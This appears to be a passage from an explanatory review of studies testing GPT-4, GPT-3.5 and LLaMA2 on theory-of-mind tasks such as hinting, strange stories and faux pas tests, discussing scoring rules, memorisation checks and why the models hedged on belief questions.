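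GPT-3.5 did about as well as people, and LLaMA2 typically got about two fewer of the ten original stories right. Both GPT models were reluctant to answer on the faux pas test but not on the hinting test. The researchers attributed this to the hinting question openly inviting speculation.

The six novel hinting stories were easier than the published ones. People scored about 0.10 higher on them (r = 0.34) and LLaMA2 about 0.20 higher (r = 0.73). GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also scored higher on the novel stories, by 0.10 and 0.03, but neither difference was significant. If the models had memorised the published stories, they would be expected to score lower on the novel ones, and none did.

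The difference in difficulty makes this check less reliable, however. If the new stories are easier, a model that had memorised the old ones could score the same on both sets, because the easier material would make up for the lost help from memory. People gained about a tenth from the new stories while GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing, so a little memorisation is possible. The Bayes factor of 0.61 for GPT-3.5 is inconclusive. GPT-4's estimated gain matched people's, so its scores give no similar reason to suspect memorisation.

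### A study in which GPT-4 fell below people on hinting

Another group got a much less flattering result from the same task. Brunet-Gouet, Vidal and Roux (2023), in *Can a conversational agent pass theory-of-mind tasks?*, found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 but did not reach the average of healthy people. Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, put the two studies side by side. These are their approximate figures:

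| | Brunet-Gouet and colleagues | Strachan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 40–45% | 90% |
| People | 80% | 90% |

Holl-Etten and colleagues add that people with schizophrenia had scored about 69% in an earlier study, close to GPT-4's 67%.

A change in the model doesn't obviously explain why GPT-4 scored higher in Strachan's study than in Brunet-Gouet's. Brunet-Gouet's group used the version labelled 0314, for 14 March 2023, and Strachan's group collected its data in April. The lack of follow-up prompts in Strachan's study can't explain the difference either, since removing a second chance should lower a score. Holl-Etten and colleagues note that GPT-4 needed extra prompts in Brunet-Gouet's study to give more accurate answers, and it still reached only 67%.

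Scoring probably accounts for part of the gap. Brunet-Gouet's group scored GPT-3.5 on two scales, the original and a revised one from a project called SCOPE. *Measuring mentalizing* describes the original criteria as broad and the SCOPE criteria as more stringent. Strachan's group used a third set of criteria and scored answers as right or wrong. But people's scores differ by only about 10 points between the two studies, while GPT-4's differ by about 33. A stricter scale would explain GPT-4's larger difference only if it lowered the model's scores much more than people's.

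Holl-Etten and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 usually answered with several hypotheses, often including the correct one. A strict scorer could reject such an answer for not settling on one meaning, though a lenient scorer could accept it. It is less clear whether GPT-4 lost points in the same way.

The wording of the question also affects the score. When Brunet-Gouet and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, adding cues that a character was trying to communicate something did not help, but asking specifically about the character's intentions raised the score. In an earlier version of the paper, *Do conversational agents have a theory of mind?* (2023), they suggested that ChatGPT can answer direct questions about intentions but does not regularly take them into account unprompted. If so, a question that points towards what the speaker wants will produce a higher score than a vaguer one about what the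 speaker means.

No experiment has isolated which of these differences matters most. But the two studies, a few months apart, used tasks with the same name, and GPT-4 ranked above people in one and below them in the other. How it compares with people on hinting therefore depends heavily on how the test is given and marked.

### Strange stories

Happé developed the strange stories in 1994 as a more advanced test of theory of mind. They involve lies, misunderstandings and attempts to manipulate someone.

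In one story, Simon has stolen and hidden his brother Jim's ping-pong paddle. Jim knows that Simon never tells the truth. Jim has searched everywhere except the cupboard and under Simon's bed, so he asks Simon which of the two places it is in. Simon says it is under the bed. The respondent must explain why Jim will look in the cupboard.

The question reveals what Jim will do, so the points depend entirely on the explanation. These answers are shortened from the examples in the supplement.

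| Points | Answer | Why it gets this score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Jim won't look in the cupboard, because Simon told him the paddle is under the bed. | It overlooks Simon's lying and contradicts the question. |
| 1 | Simon lied about the hiding place, so Jim can't trust him and needs to check both places. | It recognises the lie but not that Jim can use it to work out where the paddle is. |
| 2 | Jim knows Simon always lies, so when Simon says it is under the bed, Jim concludes that it is in the cupboard. | It explains the search by what Jim knows and what he infers from it. |

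The 1-point answer is close to a full-mark answer. It mentions trust, which is a mental state, but loses a point because it leaves out the end of Jim's reasoning. Such fine distinctions help explain why the scorers agreed less often on strange stories than on any other test.

GPT-4's lead was larger on the strange stories than on irony or hinting. The eight original stories were worth 16 points, so a difference of 0.13 is about two points, or one story missed completely or two explained only partly. Partial answers were uncommon, so lower scores probably came more often from missing a whole story. GPT-4's scores on these stories varied so little that the researchers could not calculate a Bayes factor for its original and novel items.

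Neither people nor any of the models did significantly worse on the four novel stories. For people, the Bayes factor was 0.22, which favours equal difficulty by about four and a half to one. This makes the check for memorisation cleaner than on hinting, where the new stories were easier. The check also answers Brunet-Gouet and colleagues' worry that the model in their own study did well on the published strange stories because it might already have known the test. For GPT-3.5, the Bayes factor was 1.46, too close to 1 to favour either conclusion.

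The size of GPT-4's lead depends on the people it is compared with. Holl-Etten and colleagues describe a study by Attanasio and colleagues in which GPT-4 scored 100% on an Italian adaptation, which was comparable to the score of neurotypical people. GPT-3.5 scored 84% and had trouble with persuasion and double bluffs, where a character tells the truth expecting not to be believed. In *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?*, Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues (2026) likewise found the later GPT-4o comparable to people on their own adaptation.

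Besides theory of mind, a high score requires following the plot, keeping track of the details and writing a complete explanation, and GPT-4 is good at all three. Babarczy and colleagues describe a version of the test by White and colleagues that accounts for this by adding control stories about physical events. Someone who does better only on the stories about people's thoughts probably has an advantage in reasoning about minds, but doing better on both kinds may just reflect more careful reading or fuller writing. Strachan and colleagues took scoring rules from White's version but used only the stories about mental states, so their results cannot show which kind of advantage GPT-4 had.

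## The faux pas test: GPT-4 below people, LLaMA2 above them

The usual ranking reversed on the faux pas test. LLaMA2, the weakest model on irony, hinting and strange stories, did better than people, and GPT-4 did much worse than people.

### Four questions about a pair of curtains

Baron-Cohen and colleagues published the faux pas test in 1999. Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg (2023), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Perform on Faux Pas Tests?*, explain that it was meant to help identify autism and Asperger syndrome in children aged 7 to 11. It is harder than most clinical tests of theory of mind, which suit a mental age of four to six. Typically developing children aged 9 to 11 get an average of 8.2 of the 10 faux pas stories right.

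Strachan and colleagues illustrate the test with a story about Jill, who has just moved house and bought new curtains with her mother. She has only just put them up when her best friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and hopes that Jill is going to get some new ones. Jill asks whether Lisa likes the rest of the bedroom. The respondent then answers four questions:

1. Did someone in the story say something that they should not have said? (Yes.)
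2. What did they say that they should not have said? (That the curtains are horrible.)
3. A question about the plot, different for each story, to check that the respondent has followed it.
4. Did Lisa know that the curtains were new? (No.)

The last of these, the belief question, requires an inference, because the story never states that Lisa didn't know the curtains were new. A best friend probably wouldn't insult curtains she knew Jill had just chosen, and Lisa would have little reason to hope Jill gets new ones unless she thought these were old. The reader also has to see that Jill will be hurt even though Lisa meant no harm.

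Under the original rules, a respondent must answer all four questions correctly to get the point for a story. Strachan's team counted only the belief question, giving 1 point for "no" and 0 for anything else, including "it is unclear". They chose this rule after looking at the human answers, where several people had lost points on the first question despite understanding the speaker. Choosing a scoring rule after seeing the data can bias a result, so it matters that they also reported scores under the original rule.

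Strachan's team also made a more important change by using only faux pas stories. Shapira and colleagues had included ten control stories from the published test, in which nobody gives offence. In one of them, Simon drops a toy car that he gave Robert for his birthday, and Robert tells him not to worry because it was an accident. The expected answer to the belief question is then "yes". In Strachan's version the right answer was "no" all fifteen times, so a respondent who always said "no" would get a perfect score.

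### The scores

On the ten original stories, GPT-4 scored 0.40 below people (r = 0.55), GPT-3.5 scored 0.80 below them (r = 0.72, P < 0.001) and LLaMA2 scored 0.10 above them (r = 0.44, P = 0.002). LLaMA2 answered every question correctly in 14 of its 15 sessions, so these differences imply typical scores of roughly nine out of ten for people, five for GPT-4 and one for GPT-3.5. LLaMA2's near-perfect score may just reflect the bias toward answering "did not know" that the researchers suspected.

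GPT-4's scores on the faux pas test varied a lot between stories. It scored at or near 100% on a few and much lower on others, whereas its scores on the other tests hardly varied from story to story. GPT-3.5 scored close to zero on every faux pas story except one.

Results were similar on the five novel stories. People scored about 0.10 higher on these than on the original stories (r = 0.29, P = 0.029), while GPT-3.5 scored about 0.10 lower (r = 0.69, P = 0.002). Neither GPT-4 nor LLaMA2 showed a significant difference. LLaMA2's Bayes factor of 0.43 favours equal performance by a little over two to one, but GPT-4's 0.77 is too close to 1 to favour either conclusion.

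GPT-3.5's drop is unlikely to reflect memorisation because, as Strachan and colleagues point out, the model did so badly on the original stories that familiarity can hardly have helped it. The same reasoning applies to GPT-4, since the published answer to the belief question is "no" for every faux pas story and a model repeating published answers would have scored far higher than GPT-4 did.

### What the wrong answers looked like

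Both GPT models correctly answered that the listener would feel insulted or hurt, and sometimes added details about why the remark might offend. They made their errors on the belief question. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 answered that this was "unclear from the story". Other answers stated that there was not enough information, or offered two possibilities: the speaker might not have known, or might have known and been expressing an opinion.

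Almost all the errors were answers like these. The article reports that only two of 349 responses stated that the character did know, but it doesn't make clear what the 349 responses were. In the review file published by Nature Human Behaviour, the researchers call them responses coded as errors, and the totals support this. Two GPT models each answered 15 stories in 15 sessions, which makes 450 answers to the belief question. So 349 is too small to be the total, and too large to cover only the ten original stories, which account for 300 answers. If all 349 were errors, then in 347 of them the model declined to say whether the speaker knew.

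The distinction matters because "yes, she knew" and "it is unclear" both score 0. Someone who thinks Lisa knew about the curtains has taken a blunder for a deliberate insult. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 almost never made that mistake. If they had been guessing between "yes" and "no", about half their answers would have been "yes".

The researchers also used the form of the errors to answer one of the referees' objections. The theory-of-mind referee had asked GPT-4 the first question fifteen times without any story, allowing only "yes" or "no", and it almost always answered "yes". Its correct answers to that question are therefore weak evidence that it had noticed anything offensive. The details it gave about why a remark might hurt are better evidence. The researchers replied that a bias towards "yes" could not explain the low scores on the belief question, because it would have produced many answers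 stating that the speaker knew.

These answers do not show whether the models had inferred that Lisa probably didn't know. A model would answer "it is unclear" if it had drawn no conclusion, but also if it had drawn this one and kept to what the story states.

### Two other ways to score the answers

In the supplement, Strachan and colleagues rescored the same answers under the original rule, which required all four to be correct. The models' scores barely changed, but people's fell significantly, almost entirely because of the first question. A sizeable minority thought its wording, "something that they should not have said", was about whether the speaker was to blame. One wrote, "no he didn't say anything wrong because he didn't know". Many who answered "no" still identified the offensive remark in their answer to the next question.

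The original rule gives that answer no point, but its writer clearly used theory of mind, inferring what the speaker did not know and excusing the remark for that reason. The belief question is therefore a better measure of what the researchers wanted to test, even though they chose it late.

The ranking was the same under both rules. The last column of the table, calculated from the supplement's test statistics, gives the share of all possible pairings of a person with a session in which the person scored higher, counting ties as half.

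| Model | Difference from people, belief question only | Difference from people, all four answers | Pairings in which the person scored higher, all four answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −0.40 | −0.27 | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.80 | −0.67 | 97% |
| LLaMA2 | +0.10 | +0.13 | 27% |

The two columns of differences probably do not cover the same stories. The values in the first are multiples of a tenth, which fits the ten original stories, and those in the second are multiples of a fifteenth, which fits all fifteen. The exact amount by which GPT-4's gap shrank therefore may not mean much. But people still scored clearly higher than GPT-4 (P = 0.002), so the late choice of scoring rule did not create the result.

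In the second recoding, the researchers scored the belief question more leniently. They gave a point to any answer that mentioned the speaker's ignorance as a possibility, even if it also mentioned the opposite. An answer that Lisa might or might not have remembered now counted as correct. They thought GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 might have been losing points for expressing uncertainty after finding the right answer.

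The scores rose only slightly, and the increase was not significant. Most of the wrong answers evidently contained only a statement that the story didn't provide the information, with no mention that the speaker might have been unaware. The two kinds of answer are hard to separate, since "it is unclear whether Lisa knew" already implies that she may not have known. Still, the result limits what anyone can conclude from the original test. If GPT-4 had identified ignorance as the most likely explanation, most of its wrong answers didn't show this, so the evidence has to come from asking in a different way.

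### Whether "no" should be the only right answer

The referee who had asked for a downloadable model also doubted the answer key. The first manuscript illustrated the test with a different story, in which Uncle Tom tells his hosts that he doesn't like apple pie when they have made him one. The expected answer is that he did not know what kind of pie it was. The referee agreed with ChatGPT that this was unclear, because Tom might have known and assumed that his hosts were aware of his dislike, when they had forgotten it. The same thing had happened to someone close to the referee with a banana cake, and the baker was offended but also recognised their own mistake. The referee called it "highly questionable" to treat the test as reliable if it penalised a noncommittal answer.

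The human data partly support this. In their reply, published in Nature Human Behaviour, the researchers reported that people averaged 78.40% on the apple-pie story, the second-lowest score on any item. They replaced it as the example in the article with the story about the curtains, on which people averaged 92.16%. About 11 of the 51 participants therefore missed the first story, and 4 missed the second. The new example makes the test easier to understand, but it also makes the test look less ambiguous than it is. The researchers did add a chart of the scores on every item to the supplement.

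The stories differ in how strongly they support "no". Albergo's doctoral thesis *Decoding Minds*, which contains an earlier version of the study, uses one of the clearest as an example. James gives Richard a toy aeroplane for his birthday, and months later James accidentally drops it. Richard tells him not to worry, saying he never liked it and "someone" gave it to him for his birthday. Calling James "someone" to his face is strong evidence that Richard has forgotten who gave him the toy. Lisa's hope that Jill will get new curtains is weaker evidence of the same kind. Uncle Tom's remark would make almost as much sense if he knew what was in the pie.

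Yet ambiguity alone does not explain GPT-4's low score. A respondent sensitive to ambiguity would hesitate only over the ambiguous stories. GPT-4 also hesitated over the curtains story, where more than nine in ten people gave the same answer. The supplement reports no systematic pattern of people and models failing on the same stories. This comparison of item scores was not a formal test, but it gives no sign that GPT-4 was unsure about the same stories as people were.

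People also disagreed with the answer key in a different way from the GPT models. According to the researchers' reply, almost none of the human participants gave noncommittal answers, so most of those who missed the apple-pie story must have answered that Tom did know. This may be partly because the models gave longer answers, which left more room for qualifications. But people also seem to have taken the question to ask for the most sensible interpretation of the story, while the GPT models usually answered as if it asked what the text had established.

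On that literal reading, "it is unclear" is a defensible answer to nearly every faux pas story. GPT-4's low score is good evidence that it answered differently from people, but much weaker evidence that it misunderstood the stories.

One of the ten original stories has a different flaw. Emma badly wants to win a story competition, but Alice wins it while Emma is away from school. The next day Alice says, "I'm sorry about your story." Emma asks what she means, and Alice replies, "Oh nothing." The belief question is whether Alice realised that Emma hadn't heard the results. The expected answer is "no", because Alice didn't realise this when she first spoke. But her "Oh nothing" suggests she then realised it, so "yes" is just as reasonable. People and models both answered "yes", and Strachan and colleagues accepted that answer for this story only. The overall pattern of results held when they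 left the story out.

This exception may explain two oddities in GPT-3.5's results. The Emma story comes first in the test and was the easiest to pass, because both "yes" and "no" were accepted. That makes it a good candidate for the one story on which GPT-3.5 did not score close to zero. If so, GPT-3.5's scores declined over the session only because the easiest story came first, which would explain why the decline disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order. The Emma story could also explain GPT-3.5's drop of a tenth on the novel stories, because each of the ten stories is worth a tenth of the score and none of the new ones had a second accepted answer.

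### An earlier faux pas study with the opposite interpretation

Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg had already noticed ChatGPT's evasive answers. They gave 14 language models the ten faux pas stories and the ten control stories, and a language researcher and a clinical psychologist judged the answers. They first asked only whether someone had said something they should not have, and let the models answer freely. All 20 of ChatGPT's answers equivocated, with phrases such as "difficult to say for sure", although 18 also contained the correct answer. None of the other five models in that comparison equivocated.

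Shapira and colleagues considered such answers misleading. A reader may think the model has understood because its answer discusses the characters' feelings fluently and mentions the right possibility, even if it also suggests the wrong one and never settles on either. Shapira and colleagues called this the ELIZA effect, after an early chatbot whose users credited it with more understanding than it had. Strachan and colleagues later took nearly the opposite view of similar behaviour, arguing that the hedging hid a correct inference. Neither view can be established from the hedged answers alone.

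To get clear answers, Shapira's group then restricted the models to "yes" or "no" on the first and last questions and told them to choose the most probable answer if in doubt. A story counted as correct only if all four answers were right. ChatGPT got 3 of the 10 faux pas stories right, and the best models, two versions of Google's Flan-T5, got 4. Children averaged 8.2, and the group concluded that the models lacked a strong theory of mind.

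A further experiment supported that conclusion. The researchers asked ChatGPT to write ten faux pas stories, and eight qualified. But all eight stated outright what the speaker did not realise, for instance that a woman she was insulting was a guest at the same dinner party. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the statement implicit, it either left the story unchanged or deleted the statement, so that readers could no longer tell that the woman was in the room. The published stories work as a test because readers must infer the speaker's ignorance, and ChatGPT could not write a story that required this inference.

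But ChatGPT did much better on the belief question alone, answering 7 of the 10 correctly. GPT-3.5 typically got about one in ten right in Strachan's study, where it could answer freely. ChatGPT ran on a GPT-3.5 model at the time, so the instruction to pick the most probable answer may explain much of the difference. The comparison is rough because Shapira and colleagues took only one answer per question and the model versions may have differed.

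ChatGPT also answered 9 of the 10 belief questions correctly on the control stories, which makes the 7 out of 10 more informative. In the control example that Shapira and colleagues print, the expected answer is "yes", so a model that always said "no" would have got it wrong. The question in that example mistakenly asks whether Simon knew that Robert had given him the car, when Simon had given it to Robert.

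## Asking which explanation is more likely

Strachan and colleagues set out three hypotheses about why GPT-4 answered that it was unclear whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. To choose between these hypotheses, they repeated the faux pas test with a different last question.

### Three explanations for "it is unclear"

Under the failure of inference hypothesis, the model never works out what the speaker believed. The researchers use "inference" broadly, for any reasoning that derives a conclusion from premises, without claiming that a model reasons as a brain does. The story about Lisa doesn't state the premise that it is rude to call a friend's newly bought curtains horrible. A model that cannot bring in such social knowledge cannot infer Lisa's state of mind.

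GPT-4's other answers already count against the broadest form of this hypothesis. It correctly answered that the listeners in these stories would feel hurt, which requires the same unstated knowledge about rudeness. But a model could predict that Jill will be hurt and still fail to infer Lisa's ignorance from her remark, so a narrower failure remained possible.

In the philosophical puzzle that gives the Buridan's ass hypothesis its name, a donkey starves between two equally appealing bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Under this hypothesis, a model identifies both possibilities, that Lisa knew and that she did not, but doesn't rank one above the other. Some of the GPT models' answers looked like this, though giving credit for every answer that mentioned the speaker's possible ignorance had barely raised their scores.

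The researchers favoured a third hypothesis, hyperconservatism, in which the model works out the possible explanations and identifies ignorance as the most likely, but is too cautious to commit to it.

### Confidence and the cost of a mistake

A small calculation shows exactly how these hypotheses differ. The example is invented, and neither its formula nor its numbers come from Strachan's study.

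Let p be the model's confidence that Lisa did not know. If the model answers "no", it gains b when this is right and loses c when it is wrong. If it answers "it is unclear", it gains and loses nothing. The average gain from answering "no" is

p × b − (1 − p) × c

and this is above zero only when

p > c / (b + c)

If a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains, the threshold is 0.5, and the model should commit to whichever answer it thinks more likely. If a wrong answer loses 19 times as much, the threshold rises to 19/20, or 0.95. A model that is 90% confident would then lose b on average by committing (0.9b − 0.1 × 19b = −b), so it does better to answer "it is unclear". But if someone asks the same model which explanation is more likely, it can answer "she did not know", because that only requires p to be above 0.5.

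Under the hyperconservatism hypothesis, p is high but the threshold is higher. Under the Buridan's ass hypothesis, p is close to 0.5. Under the failure of inference hypothesis, the model has no value of p that depends on what Lisa said.

The calculation also shows how a model could look overcautious without being so. Suppose people are 90% sure Lisa did not know, GPT-4 is only 60% sure, and both need to be 80% sure before they commit. People will answer "no" and GPT-4 will answer "it is unclear", although they are equally cautious. GPT-4 will still answer correctly when asked whether it is more likely that Lisa knew or did not know. It needs only a slight preference to get that question right, but the hyperconservatism hypothesis requires it to be confident enough that a reasonable respondent would have committed.

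The theory-of-mind referee objected that a model this cautious should also fail the hinting test, since understanding a hint also requires filling in missing information. In their reply, published by Nature Human Behaviour, the researchers agreed that both tests require going beyond the text. They argued that the hinting question invites speculation, while the faux pas question also requires committing to one conclusion. In terms of the calculation, they proposed that the threshold depends on the question. This is plausible but makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a high score on one task and a low score on another would no longer be evidence against it.

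### The new question

The follow-up, the faux pas likelihood test, used the same 15 stories and the same first three questions, but changed the last one. In the story about the toy aeroplane, the old last question was whether Richard remembered that James had given it to him. The new one was whether it was "more likely that Richard remembered or did not remember" this. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each took the test in 15 new sessions in April and May 2023, so each model gave 225 answers to the last question.

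The researchers expected a different response under each hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Expected response to the likelihood question |
|---|---|
| Failure of inference | The model cannot produce the right answer even as a plausible explanation |
| Buridan's ass | The model offers several explanations as equally plausible |
| Hyperconservatism | The model answers that the speaker more likely did not know |

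Strachan and colleagues also prepared a follow-up prompt that asked for the most likely explanation of the speaker's inappropriate remark. According to their supplement, a model received it only if it had recognised that someone said something inappropriate and had then either picked the wrong option or declined to choose. A right answer without the prompt earned 2 points, a right answer after it earned 1, and a wrong answer after it earned 0. The researchers then converted the points to a proportion to compare the scores with those from the original test.

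A misprint in a figure in the first manuscript cut the question short, so the question seemed to be only whether it was more likely that the speaker knew. This confused the theory-of-mind referee, who put a question of that form to GPT-4 without any story and allowed only "yes" or "no" as answers. GPT-4 nearly always answered "yes", and the referee suspected that it was passing the test simply by agreeing. The researchers replied in the file published by Nature Human Behaviour that the real question offers two alternatives, so "yes" does not answer it. A habit of saying "yes" therefore could not have produced the scores on this question.

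### Results

GPT-4 got a perfect score, always answering that the speaker more likely did not know or remember, and it never needed the follow-up prompt. It had typically got only about half of the original stories right with the old wording.

GPT-3.5 needed the prompt on about 3% of its 225 answers (roughly 7) and failed to recognise the faux pas on about 9% (roughly 20). It got close to nine in ten correct at the first attempt, compared with about one in ten under the old wording. Its most common failure was missing that the remark was offensive, which is a different mistake from thinking that the speaker knew.

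The comparison was well controlled in several respects. Both versions used the same stories, and the GPT models took them within about a month. The prompt allowed a second chance, but GPT-4 never used it, so that cannot explain its improvement. The rewording must have caused most of the improvement. This fits the earlier study by Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg, in which ChatGPT did fairly well on the belief question after being told to choose the most probable answer when in doubt.

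No people took the likelihood test, so GPT-4's perfect score can't be compared with a human one. Strachan and colleagues list LLaMA2 sessions for this test in their data table but report scores only for the two GPT models. LLaMA2 had little room to improve, since it had answered nearly every original belief question correctly.

GPT-3.5 improved more than GPT-4 with the new question, although it was the weaker model on most of the battery. If the size of the gain measures how much correct reasoning caution had kept out of a model's answers, then caution had affected GPT-3.5 more. That is possible, since a weaker model can be more cautious. But the new question may also have been easier for reasons unrelated to caution, which would help a weaker model more.

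### The reasons the models gave

The likelihood question requires only a choice, but the models often added a reason. The researchers noticed while scoring that these reasons varied widely in quality. In the supplement, Strachan and colleagues divide the correct answers into four kinds and give an example of each, shortened here.

| Kind of answer | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | Reasoning about what the speaker would otherwise have done | Alice did not realise that Emma hadn't heard the results, or she would have been more careful not to reveal them. |
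| Event explanation | An adequate reason that relies on facts in the story | Becky did not know that Simon was sick, because she arrived after the class had heard the news. |
| Tautological explanation | A reason that assumes what it should explain | Lisa did not know the curtains were new, because she spoke without realising that Jill had just bought them. |
| No explanation | No reason, or details that do not explain anything | Richard probably did not remember the gift, because his comment suggests that he did not appreciate it. |

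Full explanations were rare in both models. Event explanations were more common, but when the models elaborated on an answer, their reasoning was most often circular, as in the example about Lisa.

The example about Richard also fails, though less obviously. His dislike of the toy doesn't suggest that he has forgotten who gave it to him, because people remember many presents they didn't like. The example leaves out the useful clue, which is that he tells James that "someone" gave it to him.

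Full explanations matter most here because they contain the reasoning that the test is supposed to require. In their first reply to the referees, published by Nature Human Behaviour, the researchers describe that reasoning as hypothetical, of the form "Had they known, they would not have said X". An event explanation can be easier to reach. Becky missed the announcement because she came in late, so a reader can work out that she doesn't know about Simon before she says anything offensive. In the curtains story, no event shows what Lisa missed, so the reader has to reason backwards from her remark.

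The supplement cautiously concludes that the models' "successes did not all follow from correct inference". The article concludes much more confidently that GPT-4, and to a lesser extent GPT-3.5, successfully inferred the speaker's mental state and that the original failures were not failures of inference. It mentions the analysis of explanations only briefly, in the discussion, as a sign that the successes may not reflect perfect or human-like reasoning.

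However, the explanations are limited evidence in either direction. A language model writes its answer one word at a time, and in most of the supplement's examples the verdict comes before the reason, so the written reason cannot have led the model to its choice. GPT-4 could have picked the right option on good grounds and then justified it badly, and a polished explanation would not prove that the choice was based on it. People often justify correct judgements badly too, and without human answers to this test nobody can tell whether the models' circular reasons were unusual. The coding was also exploratory, as the scorers developed the categories while reading the answers.

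### What a correct choice shows

The results are strong evidence against the Buridan's ass hypothesis. If GPT-4 had found the two explanations equally plausible, it should have listed both or picked between them roughly at random. The 225 answers are not fully independent, because all 15 stories in a session shared one chat and GPT-4 could have repeated its first choice. But even if it had chosen at random once per session and repeated that choice, the chance of being correct in all 15 sessions would be 1 in 32,768. GPT-4 must have had some preference for "did not know", though a slight preference can be enough to produce the same choice every time.

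The case against a failure of inference is weaker. Under this hypothesis, GPT-4 would not be able to come up with the right answer as a plausible explanation, but the likelihood question already contains that answer, next to one alternative. GPT-4 did not have to think of the possibility that Lisa was unaware of something, or identify what she was unaware of.

The follow-up prompt would have been a better test of this. It asks why the speaker made the remark without offering any options, so a model has to produce the explanation itself. But the researchers used it only after a wrong or uncertain answer to the likelihood question, and GPT-4 never gave such an answer. They did not use it in the original test, where GPT-4 gave many uncertain answers. If GPT-4 had answered "it is unclear" there and then explained, without being given options, that Lisa must have thought the curtains were old,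 the evidence that it had made the correct inference would have been considerably stronger.

Even that would leave a question about timing. Someone asked whether a colleague is coming to a party may answer "no idea". Asked whether she is more likely to come or stay at home, the same person may remember that she has an early flight and answer "stay at home". The second answer shows that the person could work it out, but not that they had already done so when they answered "no idea".

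GPT-4's results have the same gap. It chose correctly when asked which explanation was more likely, but its "it is unclear" answers came from separate chats, where the question did not ask for a comparison. GPT-4 may have compared the explanations in those chats without giving the result, which is hyperconservatism. Or it may have checked only whether the story stated the answer, without comparing the explanations. Either would produce uncertainty on the original question and a perfect score on the likelihood test, so the experiment cannot distinguish them.

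The researchers' wording shifts between the two accounts. Albergo, the study's second author, writes in the thesis version that GPT models have the competence for such inferences but "may refrain from using it" when they are uncertain. The results section of the published article likewise describes an overly conservative approach that prevented GPT-4 from committing to the likeliest explanation. But in the discussion, Strachan and colleagues write that the models may be competent yet "do not compute these inferences spontaneously to reduce uncertainty". If GPT-4 had not made the inference when it answered the original question, it had no conclusion to be cautious about. Its shortcoming would then be a failure to draw such conclusions unprompted, which is arguably more serious than excessive caution for a system that has to deal with people, because in ordinary conversation nobody stops to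 ask which explanation of a remark is more likely.

The pattern of answers does not have to involve caution either. "Did he know?" and "Is it more likely that he knew or did not know?" are different questions, and a reader who takes both literally can answer them differently without being afraid of making a mistake. The referee who found the apple-pie story unclear, for example, could have agreed that Uncle Tom more likely did not know what was in the pie, and still have held that the story does not settle whether he knew.

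The likelihood test also kept a weakness of the original test. The right answer for every story was "did not know" or its equivalent, and it is always the second option in the wording the researchers give. A model that preferred that answer whatever the speaker had said would also have scored 100%.

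## Changing the speaker's remark to test for bias

### A test that one fixed answer can pass

The speaker in every faux pas story is unaware of something, so a bias toward answering that the speaker did not know could explain both LLaMA2's near-perfect score on the original test and GPT-4's perfect score on the likelihood test.

The theory-of-mind referee had suspected the opposite bias because GPT-4 nearly always answered "yes", even when it was given no story. The referee recommended adding stories with a different correct answer.

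In their reply, published by Nature Human Behaviour, the researchers rejected a yes-bias as an explanation of their results. But they accepted that a bias towards ignorance was a more serious concern and designed the belief likelihood test to detect it.

Later work suggests that models do not generally favour "yes". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five newer models questions about legal texts, worded either as a choice between two options or as a yes-or-no question. In English, the yes-or-no wording produced 31% to 203% more answers equivalent to "no". Four of the five models also moved towards "no" when asked whether they disagreed, so they favoured the word itself rather than disagreement.

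A tendency to answer "no" would help on the original faux pas test, where "no" is the right answer to the belief question. But it cannot fully explain LLaMA2's score, because LLaMA2 also reliably answered "yes" when asked whether someone had said something they should not have. A fixed script in which somebody says the wrong thing because they did not know explains its answers better.

Control stories can expose a script like this only if they count towards the score. Holl-Etten and colleagues used an adult version of the faux pas test with ten control stories, but scored only the ten stories that contain a faux pas. A model following the script could still have done well on the questions about whether someone had said something wrong and whether the speaker knew.

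### Three remarks for each story

Strachan and colleagues wrote six new stories for the belief likelihood test, each with three alternative endings. In one story, Michael was awkward at school and spent his time writing poetry, but he has since become confident and sociable. At a ten-year reunion he meets Amanda, who was in his English class. Over drinks, she makes one of three remarks:

- **Faux pas version:** she recalls a very awkward boy from her English class who wrote poetry, and hopes he isn't there.
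- **Neutral version:** she asks where the bar is.
- **Knowledge-implied version:** she asks Michael whether he still writes poetry.

The respondent then answers four questions, as in the earlier tests. The last is whether it is more likely that Amanda "knew or didn't know" that Michael was the boy from her class.

Only the remark changes, so a model that simply prefers one answer should give it equally often in all three versions. A model that uses the remark should choose "didn't know" more often after the insult, and "knew" more often after the question about poetry, than after the neutral question about the bar. The neutral version shows whether a model responds to both kinds of evidence, because a model that recognised only signs of ignorance would still answer the other two versions differently.

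The other five stories, from the study's supplement, work in the same way.

| Story | Faux pas remark | Neutral remark | Knowledge-implied remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laura visits Olivia, who has hung Laura's painting in her living room. Olivia's son comes in. | He tells Laura that his mother has no taste in paintings. | He mentions an event next week. | He would love a portrait of himself. |
| Jeremy has parked his new, bright green sports car outside the office. Sophie arrives. | The ugliest car she has ever seen is outside. | Her alarm clock broke. | She would love to go for a ride after work. |
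| Jim invites Ann to a restaurant that his parents have just opened. | The food there was terrible. | She is going to the cinema. | She doesn't want his parents to think they are dating. |
| Jane has bought her brother Matt sweets for Christmas. | He hopes nobody bought anything as unimaginative as sweets. | He hopes everyone remembered their Christmas jumpers. | He can't wait to indulge his sweet tooth. |
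| Gareth's old hit comes on the radio in a café, and Emma, who works there, turns it off. | She hates that song. | She offers him a deal on pastries. | What funny timing, she loves that song. |

Each model answered every item 15 times, which gives 90 answers per version. Each person saw only one item, so nobody could compare the remarks and guess the purpose of the experiment.

### How the scoring works

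The researchers scored "didn't know" as −1, "unsure" as 0 and "knew" as +1, and averaged the scores for each story and version. Suppose a model answers one item 15 times, with 9 answers of "didn't know", 4 of "unsure" and 2 of "knew". These counts are invented. The average is

(9 × (−1) + 4 × 0 + 2 × 1) / 15 = −7/15 ≈ −0.47

so the model leans towards ignorance.

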